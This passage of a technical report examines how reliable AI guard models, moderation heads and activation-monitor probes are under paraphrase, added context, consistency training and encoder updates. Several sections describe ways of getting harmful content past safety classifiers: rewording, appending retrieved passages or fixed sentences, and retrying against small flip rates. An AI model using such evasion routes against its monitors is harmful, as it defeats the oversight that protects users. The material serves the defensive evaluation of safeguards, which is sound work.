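The meaning check was also weak. On a benchmark of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted met the chosen standard of similarity. The rate may be higher for texts written as paraphrases, since many of the benchmark's pairs were never meant to match. Still, one published example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the second sentence would let authorised visitors in.

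Pinneri and Louizos also ran a smaller test with paraphrases that people had written and checked. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each reworded refusal an average score above 0.95, but after some prompts the score differed from the original refusal's by as much as 0.99. A change of meaning is unlikely to explain these failures, which don't show up in the average scores.

### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. For each set of paraphrases, the procedure is:

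1. Score every paraphrase and convert the scores to logits.
2. Measure from the quartiles whether the logits have a long tail on one side.
3. Choose a target score. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th. If the logits are roughly symmetric, it is about the 40th.
4. Adjust a small set of added weights to reduce the average distance between the paraphrases' scores and the target.

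For example, suppose five paraphrases have logits of −1, −0.8, −0.6, 0.5 and 3. Their scores average 0.50, right at the threshold. The long tail is on the safe side, so the target is the 25th percentile, a logit of −0.8 (a score of 0.31). Training then pulls the two high-scoring paraphrases towards "unsafe". Using the average as the target often reduced flips further, but it pushed scores upwards and lowered accuracy.

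| Guard model | Average flip rate before | Average flip rate after | Benchmark accuracy before | Benchmark accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
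| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

The averages before training weight the three score groups equally, regardless of how many responses each contains, so they are not the share of all responses that flipped. Even so, the improvement is large in every model. Among confidently unsafe responses, the flip rate fell from about 50% to 10% for the larger models and from about 55% to 7% for the smaller ones.

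The method gives no certificate, because training brings the scores of sampled paraphrases closer together but does not limit the score of any other paraphrase. On styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk, the flip rate fell for all six models on confidently unsafe responses. It rose for three models on confidently safe responses, including Granite Guardian 8B, whose rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

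A consistent model can also be wrong. The training uses no labels, so if a guard model wrongly accepts most paraphrases of a harmful response, the target is the 75th percentile and training teaches the model to accept the few it had caught. ShieldGemma 2B ended with the lowest flip rate of the six models but labelled fewer than half of the benchmark responses correctly. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) describes an extreme case among models that answer questions about medical images. The model with the lowest flip rate, 1.5%, gave consistent answers that did not depend on the image in 98.5% of cases.

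Grouping responses by score can also create an apparent improvement. Dividing every logit by a constant cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous responses from 50% to 3%. Pinneri and Louizos explain that this division cannot change any label at a threshold of 0.5. It only moves responses between groups.

### Changing the text around a message

A guard model's decision can change even when the message stays the same. Many chatbots search for relevant documents and add them to the user's query. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. The models were three versions of Llama Guard and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

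Adding the passages flipped an average of 10.9% of decisions, ranging from 3% to 24% across models. On average, 72% of a model's flips went from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, and about nine in ten of its flips were errors, so it newly missed about 22% of the harmful queries and newly caught about 2%. When the models judged chatbot responses instead, 8.4% of decisions flipped. She and colleagues labelled 150 of those flips by hand and found that 64% were errors.

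Encyclopaedia text seems to make everything look safer to the models. On 1,569 harmless queries, about 14% of decisions flipped, but only a third of those flips were errors. One passage was enough to cause many flips, and further passages added few. Telling the models to ignore the passages reduced flips on queries for three of the five models, but for four it raised the share of flips that were errors. No certificate described so far covers a change of this size. Five passages of at least 1,000 characters add several hundred words, while CERT-ED's vote on randomly shortened copies certified only a handful of inserted words.

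A single added sentence can also change a moderation model's decision. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) placed fixed sentences before or after 300 harmful chatbot replies and left the replies unchanged. Llama Guard 4 then labelled as safe up to 12.3% of the replies it had correctly flagged, depending on the sentence. GPT-4o-mini did so for up to 19.9% with one grading prompt and 1.7% with another that told it to judge only the content. No sentence changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's correct decisions on harmful replies and refusals combined. This was less than the 1.5% of replies on which its decisions differed when it judged the same text three times. Human annotators confirmed that 90 of 100 changed decisions were errors.

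*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports a similar divide. Added text flipped 3.4% of a dedicated classifier's correct detections, compared with 57% to 100% for three small general-purpose models, though the 100% figure comes from only 16 texts.

The lowest rates come from guards for AI agents, which decide whether to block an agent's next action. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards on 1,220 actions arising from 58 user requests. Each request was reworded in six ways: one with typos, four by a language model in different styles, and one by a person. Two language models checked that each paraphrase described the same task, and a person read every one.

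A control test measured how often each guard changed its decision when only the spacing changed. gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its decisions, almost as many as under paraphrase, so most of its instability under paraphrase was noise rather than a response to wording. After subtracting this noise, rewording changed at most 1.4% of decisions for general-purpose guards and 3.5% for the most sensitive guard built for agents. Translation had a larger effect. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, it changed 1.5% of decisions for French and 4.4% for Amharic, again after subtracting noise.

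These low rates don't show that the same models would resist reworded abuse, because Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed the request but not the action being judged. The most accurate guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same decisions when they removed the request.

### What a count of flips can establish

Suppose a team draws 300 independent paraphrases of a message from one generator and none changes the decision. If the true flip rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the flip rate is below about 1%. Like the earlier bound from 25 rewordings, this one applies only to that generator's paraphrases of that message.

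The bound is weaker if the paraphrases are not independent. If a test uses ten paraphrases of each of 30 messages and the classifier treats all ten versions of a message alike, the test contains only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises to 9.5%. A similar dependence appeared in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test, where translating a single request into Turkish raised the share of its 26 actions that one guard blocked from 12% to 92%. They note that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow because many actions share a request.

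A low flip rate also offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. At a 3% flip rate, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. At 1%, it is 18%. These figures assume that every message is equally vulnerable. If 3% of messages always flip and the rest never do, 20 attempts with one randomly chosen message have only a 3% chance of producing a flip. But an attacker who can switch messages will soon find a vulnerable one, and one who learns from each refusal may do better. A test report should show how flips are distributed across messages as well as the average flip rate.

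The same arithmetic explains part of the gap between studies. If each paraphrase has a 6.7% chance of flipping the label, a set of ten independent paraphrases contains at least one flip half the time. The rates of 36% to 75% for confidently unsafe responses are the share of sets with at least one flip, so they are not directly comparable with rates per decision.

### How large a paraphrase is

Word edits allow the clearest comparison with certificates. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) had three language models paraphrase texts from nine English datasets, most of which contain sentences of about ten words. They divided the number of word edits by the length of the longer text, and the averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.81. At those rates, paraphrasing a ten-word sentence takes about five to eight edits. A language model rated the similarity of meaning at 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5.

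*Sentence Smith* (2025) reports a similar result for 11,457 sentences paraphrased by ChatGPT. On average, 40% of the distinct words in an original and its paraphrase appeared in both. If both versions have the same number of distinct words, the paraphrase keeps about 57% of the original's.

The certified radii are much smaller than the number of edits in a paraphrase. CERT-ED, which counts the same kinds of word edit, had a median radius of three on news texts averaging 38 words. At the rates Frank and Afli measured, a paraphrase of such a text would take 21 to 31 edits, seven to ten times that radius. Masking that keeps 5 of 50 words can certify at most six changes. LipsLev's radii are smaller still, at one or two characters. Certificates for synonym lists allow every word to change, but they don't cover new sentence structures or words outside the lists.

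Distances between pooled embeddings are harder to compare. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found that the cosine similarity between a text and its paraphrase was typically above 0.9, which for unit-length embeddings means a distance below 0.45. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) found similarities of 0.62 to 0.78 for mathematical statements, or distances of 0.66 to 0.87. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which describes a collection of hate speech rewritten in neutral language, treats two texts as having the same meaning if their similarity exceeds 0.70, which allows distances up to 0.77.

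The linear head in the earlier example has a weight vector of length 4, so a message must score at least 0.86 to be certified to a distance of 0.45, and at least 0.97 for a distance of 0.87. Blatant abuse could plausibly score that high, but borderline messages are less likely to, and they are also the ones someone is more likely to get past the filter.

That head is invented, however, and the three measurements come from different encoders and different kinds of text. Encoders also respond differently to rewording. When Frank and Afli tested five encoders on paraphrased text, the encoders' average scores on similarity tasks fell by 1.7 to 5.1 points. The certified radii from toxic-comment classifiers can't be used instead, because they cover shifts in token embeddings, and neither can those from the circulant head, which apply to image features. A valid comparison needs the certified radius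 and the paraphrase distances from the same encoder, and no published study appears to report both for a moderation head.

The nearest substitute is Casadio and colleagues' work on filtering medical questions, which used the same encoder for the certified cubes and the rewordings. Almost none of the reworded questions fell inside the cubes that were small enough to verify reliably.

A paraphrase outside the certified radius may still get the same label as the original. With a linear head, only movement along the weight vector changes the logit. If an embedding with 3,072 coordinates moved 0.45 in a random direction, typically only about 0.008 of that movement would lie along the weight vector, changing the example head's logit by about 0.03. But rewording does not move embeddings in random directions. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) reports that replacing the same phrase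 in many image captions shifts their embeddings in correlated directions. If a common way of rewording abuse moves embeddings against the weight vector, it will lower the scores of many harmful messages.

### Small certificates and untried attacks

Critics of certification can argue that a tiny certified radius provides almost no information about real evasion. Chen and colleagues' certified toxicity classifier covers shifts of about 0.3% of the range of its token embeddings. A user who rewrites a whole sentence leaves that region, even without knowing that a certificate exists. A team choosing between two guard models would learn more about their resistance to rewording by testing both on the same thousand reworded messages than by comparing their certificates.

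Defenders of certification can reply that tests don't measure robustness to attacks nobody tried, and the studies above support them. A team that had tested OpenAI's service only with back-translation would have seen a change of at most 6 points, while rewriting by GPT-3.5 produced changes of up to 32. Before consistency training, Granite Guardian 8B changed its verdict on 0.06% of confidently safe responses with ordinary paraphrases and 18.9% with unusual styles. Thapliyal's jailbreak detector withstood a search for small embedding shifts but not an attack that swapped whole tokens. A valid certificate guarantees that no change in its set will alter the classifier's verdict, whether or not anyone tested that change.

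A proof or an exhaustive check can replace sampling when the change is a misspelling or a few altered words, but moderation teams currently have only tests for rewritten sentences. No certificate covers free paraphrase, so there is no proven lower bound on robust accuracy. If a classifier withstands 95% of paraphrase attacks, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

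## When the encoder changes: does a certificate transfer?

A head's certificate covers a ball of vectors around one embedding and assumes a fixed encoder. But companies update and replace encoders, and an operator that buys embeddings through an API, as LionGuard 2's does, may have little control over when this happens. After an update, the same message gets a different embedding. This change, called encoder drift, can move the message's embedding outside the ball that the old certificate covers.

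### How much of the radius survives

Suppose the old encoder turns a message into z, and the head has a certified radius r around z. The new encoder turns the same message into z_new. To keep using the old head, the operator needs a map T from the new embedding space to the old one. T may leave the vector unchanged after a light update, but a different encoder requires a map fitted on texts embedded with both encoders. Let e be the distance between T(z_new) and z.

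By the triangle inequality, every point within r − e of T(z_new) lies within r of z and therefore gets the same label. At least r − e of the radius survives, measured in the old space. If T multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, write ‖T‖ for the matrix's spectral norm. Moving z_new by a distance s then moves T(z_new) by at most ‖T‖·s, so the radius in the new space is at least

(r − e) / ‖T‖.

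The earlier linear head has a weight vector of length 4, so a message with a logit of 1.2 has r = 0.30. If e = 0.10, at least 0.20 of that radius remains in the old space. This guarantees a radius of 0.10 in the new space if ‖T‖ = 2, or 0.20 if T is a rotation, which has norm 1. If e is 0.30 or more, the bound gives no guarantee, although the label may well stay the same.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the whole drift points toward the decision boundary. If the embedding drifts by 0.10 at right angles to the weight vector and T is a rotation, the logit stays at 1.2 and the radius stays at 0.30.

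An operator that already has z_new can calculate the exact radius directly. A linear head applied after T is also a linear head on the new embeddings, so its radius is its margin divided by the length of its combined weight vector. This radius is never smaller than the bound. The bound is useful mainly when someone can limit e in advance, for example when a provider guarantees that a compressed encoder's outputs stay within 0.05 of the original's.

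### Why an average drift is not enough

The guarantee for a message depends on its own e. If e averages 0.10 over a test set, it could still be 0.30 or more for up to a third of the messages. That would use up the whole radius in the example, and an attacker can search for those messages.

Paraphrases make the requirement harder to meet. If a paraphrase was at distance d from the original under the old encoder, its mapped embedding after the update can be as far from z as d plus the paraphrase's own drift. A guarantee for unseen paraphrases therefore carries over only if there is a limit on e for wordings that nobody has tested.

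Drift varies between texts. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, fitted maps from the sentence encoder MPNet back to an older one, MiniLM, so a search engine could keep its old index. On news texts, the 1% to 5% of queries where the map failed mostly involved rare entities or items on the boundary between topics, where drift was larger than average. New slang and borderline abuse might cause similar trouble in moderation, though Vejendla did not test either.

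### Comparing certificates across encoders

Radii from two encoders can't be compared directly. Multiplying every embedding by 10 and dividing the head's weights by 10 changes no decisions but makes every radius ten times larger. Real encoders differ in scale by far more than this. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured how much the internal vectors of three language models varied within a class of texts. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A shift of 1 in one coordinate is therefore about ten standard deviations in LLaMA but less than a sixtieth of one in Gemma.

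Scaling every embedding to length 1 removes the difference in length, but encoders can still spread texts over a wide or a narrow part of the sphere. A better yardstick for moderation is the distance that rewording covers in the same space:

ratio = certified radius of a message / distance from the message to its paraphrase.

A certificate covers a paraphrase if the ratio of the certified radius to the paraphrase's distance from the original message is above 1. Suppose encoder A gives a message a radius of 0.30, and the furthest of ten paraphrases is at a distance of 0.25. Encoder B gives the same message a radius of 24, and the furthest paraphrase is at a distance of 80. B's radius is 80 times A's, but its ratio is 0.3 and A's is 1.2, so only A's certificate covers all ten paraphrases. Rescaling either encoder multiplies the radius and the distance by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't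 change.

Across a test set, the share of paraphrases with a ratio above 1 is more informative than the average ratio, which a few very confident messages can inflate. The encoder limits how high the ratio can be. If an edit that should change the label lies closer to a message than the message's furthest paraphrase does, no head can label the edit correctly and also certify every paraphrase. In Koomullil's test, most short questions had a meaning-changing edit that close.

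### A reported collapse under simulated drift

The most alarming result about frozen heads comes from Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They embedded 10,000 Civil Comments comments, half of them toxic, with two Qwen language models and scaled each embedding to length 1. They trained a logistic regression on these embeddings, then altered the test embeddings to imitate an encoder update. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5.

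The AUC started between 0.85 and 0.90 and fell to about 0.50 when the drift setting σ reached 0.02 to 0.028. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that an encoder update can silently disable a safety classifier and that operators should retrain the classifier head after every update.

They describe σ = 0.02 as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about 1 degree. But in the Gaussian version of the test, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. Over 896 coordinates, the noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60, twice the radius of 0.30 in the running example. Random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees.

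According to the paper's own theory, the classifier should still do better than guessing with this much noise. Sahoo and colleagues calculate a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79, defined as the squared logit divided by the variance of the noise in the logit. A typical logit is therefore √2.79 ≈ 1.67 noise standard deviations from zero, so the noise flips its label about 5% of the time. If the logits in each class follow a normal distribution with a typical size of 1, the AUC would fall from 0.87 to about 0.81.

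Feature standardisation could explain the rest if the weight vector on the standardised coordinates had the length that Sahoo and colleagues assume, about 30. They divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before training, but their signal-to-noise calculation leaves out this step. A unit vector with 896 coordinates has a typical coordinate of 0.033, so dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the noise by about 30 or more. With the assumed weight length, the noise in the logit would have a standard deviation of about 18, and the AUC would fall to about 0.52, close to the reported value.

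The reported confidence does not fit this explanation. Noise that dominates the logits also makes them large, which raises confidence. With a standard deviation of 18, mean confidence would rise to about 0.97 instead of falling to 0.73.

The other two kinds of drift fit even less well. In the "directional" test, every embedding moves by the same fixed vector before rescaling to length 1. This adds nearly the same amount to every logit, with or without standardisation, so the ranking of comments and the AUC should barely change. The third test applies a partial rotation. At σ = 0.028, the three kinds of drift move an embedding by about 0.84, 0.03 and 0.04 respectively, yet the paper reports a similar collapse for all of them. A coding error or a step missing from the description could explain this, and rerunning the published code might show the cause.

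The paper also attributes its second finding, that toxic and acceptable comments are harder to separate in the instruction-tuned model, to alignment training. But that model has 4 billion parameters and the base model has 0.6 billion, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of alignment from the effect of size. Sahoo and colleagues simulated drift and did not measure any real update. They acknowledge that the simulation may not resemble real updates, and they list the size of real drift as an open question.

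### Real updates with the head left in place

Several later studies in 2026 used probes to measure real updates. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal vectors. In this report's terms, the language model is the encoder and a linear probe is a linear head.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained heads on two language models and kept the heads fixed while the models changed. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, had little effect. The median AUC changed by at most 0.006, and at most 3.3% of the heads in any group of quantisation methods lost 0.05 or more. After fine-tuning with small added weight matrices, 43% to 54% of heads lost at least that much. Heads for personal information were affected most. Across all the updates, 57% of them lost 0.05 or more, compared with 36% of the heads for harmful prompts and 8% of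 those for requests that a model should refuse.

A larger change did less harm in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained heads on four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from those bases. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest, a set of prompts full of alarming words, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

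In the reasoning models, the new vectors for individual prompts had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with the old ones, which gives an e of 0.28 to 0.65 for vectors scaled to length 1. A certificate with radius 0.30 would retain almost nothing under the transfer bound, even though the head ranked prompts about as well as before. The vectors turned by 16 to 38 degrees, which is comparable to the 31 degrees in the simulated collapse. The comparison is loose because real drift has structure that random noise lacks, but it shows that a turn of this size does not necessarily make a head fail.

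The two studies chose layers differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Duan included heads at six fixed depths, while Tsatsos picked the layer that worked best on the training prompts. They also tested different updates.

A certificate concerns a classifier's decisions, which can change even when the classifier still ranks prompts well. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each head's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model and kept the head and threshold. Across 18 such comparisons, the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in another. Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%.

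The comparison between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B's chat model, where the false-positive rate fell, is the most informative about certificates. The share of harmful prompts that the head flagged dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973. At least half of the harmful prompts flagged before the update were therefore no longer flagged. If each of those prompts had a certificate, its embedding must have drifted by at least the certified radius, because a smaller drift could not have changed the label. The certificates would have been correct for the old encoder but would not have helped predict the labels under the new one.

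Most of this damage came from a simple change in the scores. Shire and Kim modelled each update as a shift and a stretch of the harmless prompts' scores. This model predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons across several layers. Setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in the nine comparisons where they tested this repair. The operator then has to recompute the certificates.

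In their fine-tuning experiments, most of the drift did not affect a linear head's score. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, the average harmless prompt had moved by about 51 units in standardised coordinates, where a typical prompt lies about 64 units from the average. Only about 2 of the 51 units lay along the head's weight vector. The general bound would subtract all 51, but a bound for a linear head needs to subtract only the 2. Even that small shift came with changed results, as detection of harmful prompts rose by 27 percentage points and many more harmless prompts crossed the threshold at some layers.

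### Maps between embedding spaces

A fitted map can undo some of the drift. For each update, Duan fitted one using unlabelled texts embedded by both versions of the model. In a targeted test, the maps repaired all 111 damaged heads, counting a head as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUC or its AUC rose above 0.70. Shire and Kim applied a stricter test, which required the false-positive rate at the old threshold to return to within a factor of 1.5 of its target. Maps fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, failed this test in all 27 cases, and rotations failed it in 13 of 27. The mapped heads still ranked prompts well, so a map that preserves AUC can leave the margins wrong.

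For entirely different encoders, the distance left after mapping is large compared with the example radius of 0.30. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted rotations from new text encoders to old ones and measured the remaining error on separate documents. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network called vec2vec to translate between encoders without any text embedded by both. The distances below are root-mean-square values as a share of the embedding's length. Those for vec2vec and the reasoning models are calculated from the published cosine similarities.

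| Change of encoder | Map | Typical remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
| Base to reasoning models, Tsatsos | none | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Ten pairs of text encoders, Zhao and colleagues | rotation | 0.56 to 1.09 |
| Five text encoders in both directions, Jha and colleagues | vec2vec | 0.40 to 0.72 |

With e = 0.40, the best case for vec2vec, the example head would need a logit above 1.6 for the bound to give a nonzero radius. With e = 0.72, it would need a logit above 2.9, which corresponds to a score of 0.95. vec2vec is also nonlinear, so ‖T‖ in the bound becomes the Lipschitz constant of a neural network, which brings back the difficulty of bounding several layers.

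How much a given distance matters depends on the encoder and the texts. When vec2vec translated embeddings from the encoders GTR to E5, it reached a mean cosine similarity of 0.83 on encyclopaedia passages, and the right text was the nearest match 84% of the time. On medical records the mean similarity was almost the same, 0.82, but the right text was the nearest match only 1% of the time. Medical records resemble one another, so an error of about the same size is enough to make the wrong record the nearest match. A moderation head that must separate a threat from a joke about a threat may face the same problem.

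A map fitted on ordinary text can also be less accurate on texts about the concept being classified. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma on neutral sentences. On new neutral text, the maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's vectors. On texts about the concepts being tested, such as an answer's truthfulness or a review's sentiment, they explained only 13% to 47%, so the typical error was 73% to 93% of the vectors' spread. Heads carried between the models still kept 81% to 91% of the target head's AUC above chance, which again suggests that much of the error lay in directions the heads don't use. An operator who measured e on neutral text would have underestimated it for the concept texts, and could also underestimate it for abusive text.

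Most of the evidence on replacing text encoders comes from search engines, and the usual measure there gives little information about e. Vejendla reports that maps recovered 95% to 99% of the new encoder's search results. Zhao and colleagues object that a map with such a score can still perform worse than the old encoder, and on 14 of their 15 encoder pairs no map beat the old encoder. A moderation team should make the same comparison. If it plans to map new embeddings back into the old space to keep the old head, it could instead keep the old encoder for as long as that encoder remains available, which would avoid drift and keep the certificates valid.

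Another approach avoids fitted maps. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by the angles between its vector and those of a few hundred shared anchor texts. A head trained on these angles can be applied to any language model that has processed the same anchors. When they picked the source model using labelled data from other models, the transferred heads detected unsafe responses with an AUC of 0.864 and 0.836 on two datasets, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for heads trained on the target model itself.

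Anchors would give certificates a common unit. If a vector turns by some angle, its angle to each anchor changes by at most that amount. With 600 anchors, the list of angles moves by at most √600 ≈ 24.5 times the turn. A certified radius of 1 in the list therefore covers any turn up to 1/24.5 radians, or about 2.3 degrees. The two encoders may still place paraphrases at different angles, so a fair comparison would also need the ratio of certified radius to paraphrase distance. Bakker and Louizos did not compute certificates.

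Transferring a classifier's scores perfectly to a new encoder does not guarantee the same certified radius. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that a linear head can move exactly between two models if both represent the same set of concepts linearly. The logit stays the same, but the weight vector in the new space can have a different length. If its length doubles, the certified radius halves. The new encoder may also place paraphrases closer together or further apart.

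### New datasets and new encoders

Researchers use "transfer" for both new datasets and new encoders, but certificates behave differently in the two cases. If only the dataset changes, as in Thapliyal's tests of the jailbreak head on new benchmarks, the Lipschitz constant stays the same. Each new message gets a valid radius from its own margin, and only the certified accuracy needs measuring again. If the encoder changes, the old certificates are centred on vectors that no longer represent the messages. Bakker and Louizos test the two changes separately and together, which makes it easier to see which one causes a loss.

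No published study appears to have tested whether a certificate survives a change of encoder. Such a test would compute each message's radius with the old encoder, measure how far the message and its paraphrases drift under the new one, and compare the radius this predicts with one computed directly on the new encoder. Casadio and colleagues and Kezins and colleagues both compared encoders, but they ran the verification separately for each. The closest work on transferring certified robustness is on images. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) uses a robust image classifier to train newer ones, then measures certified accuracy on each new classifier. The training transfers robustness, but each new classifier still needs its own certificates.

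*Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) makes a similar point about a different kind of certificate, which indicates whether a particular method can safely adapt a model to new data. The calculation uses the model's representation before the update, so the certificate does not generally apply to updates that change that representation.

Recertifying a small head after an encoder change takes little compute. The operator embeds a stored set of labelled messages and paraphrases with the new encoder, retrains the head or resets its threshold, and recalculates the margins and radii. Assembling a labelled test set that includes current slang and recent evasion attempts takes much longer, and the old certificates are not a substitute for that test set.
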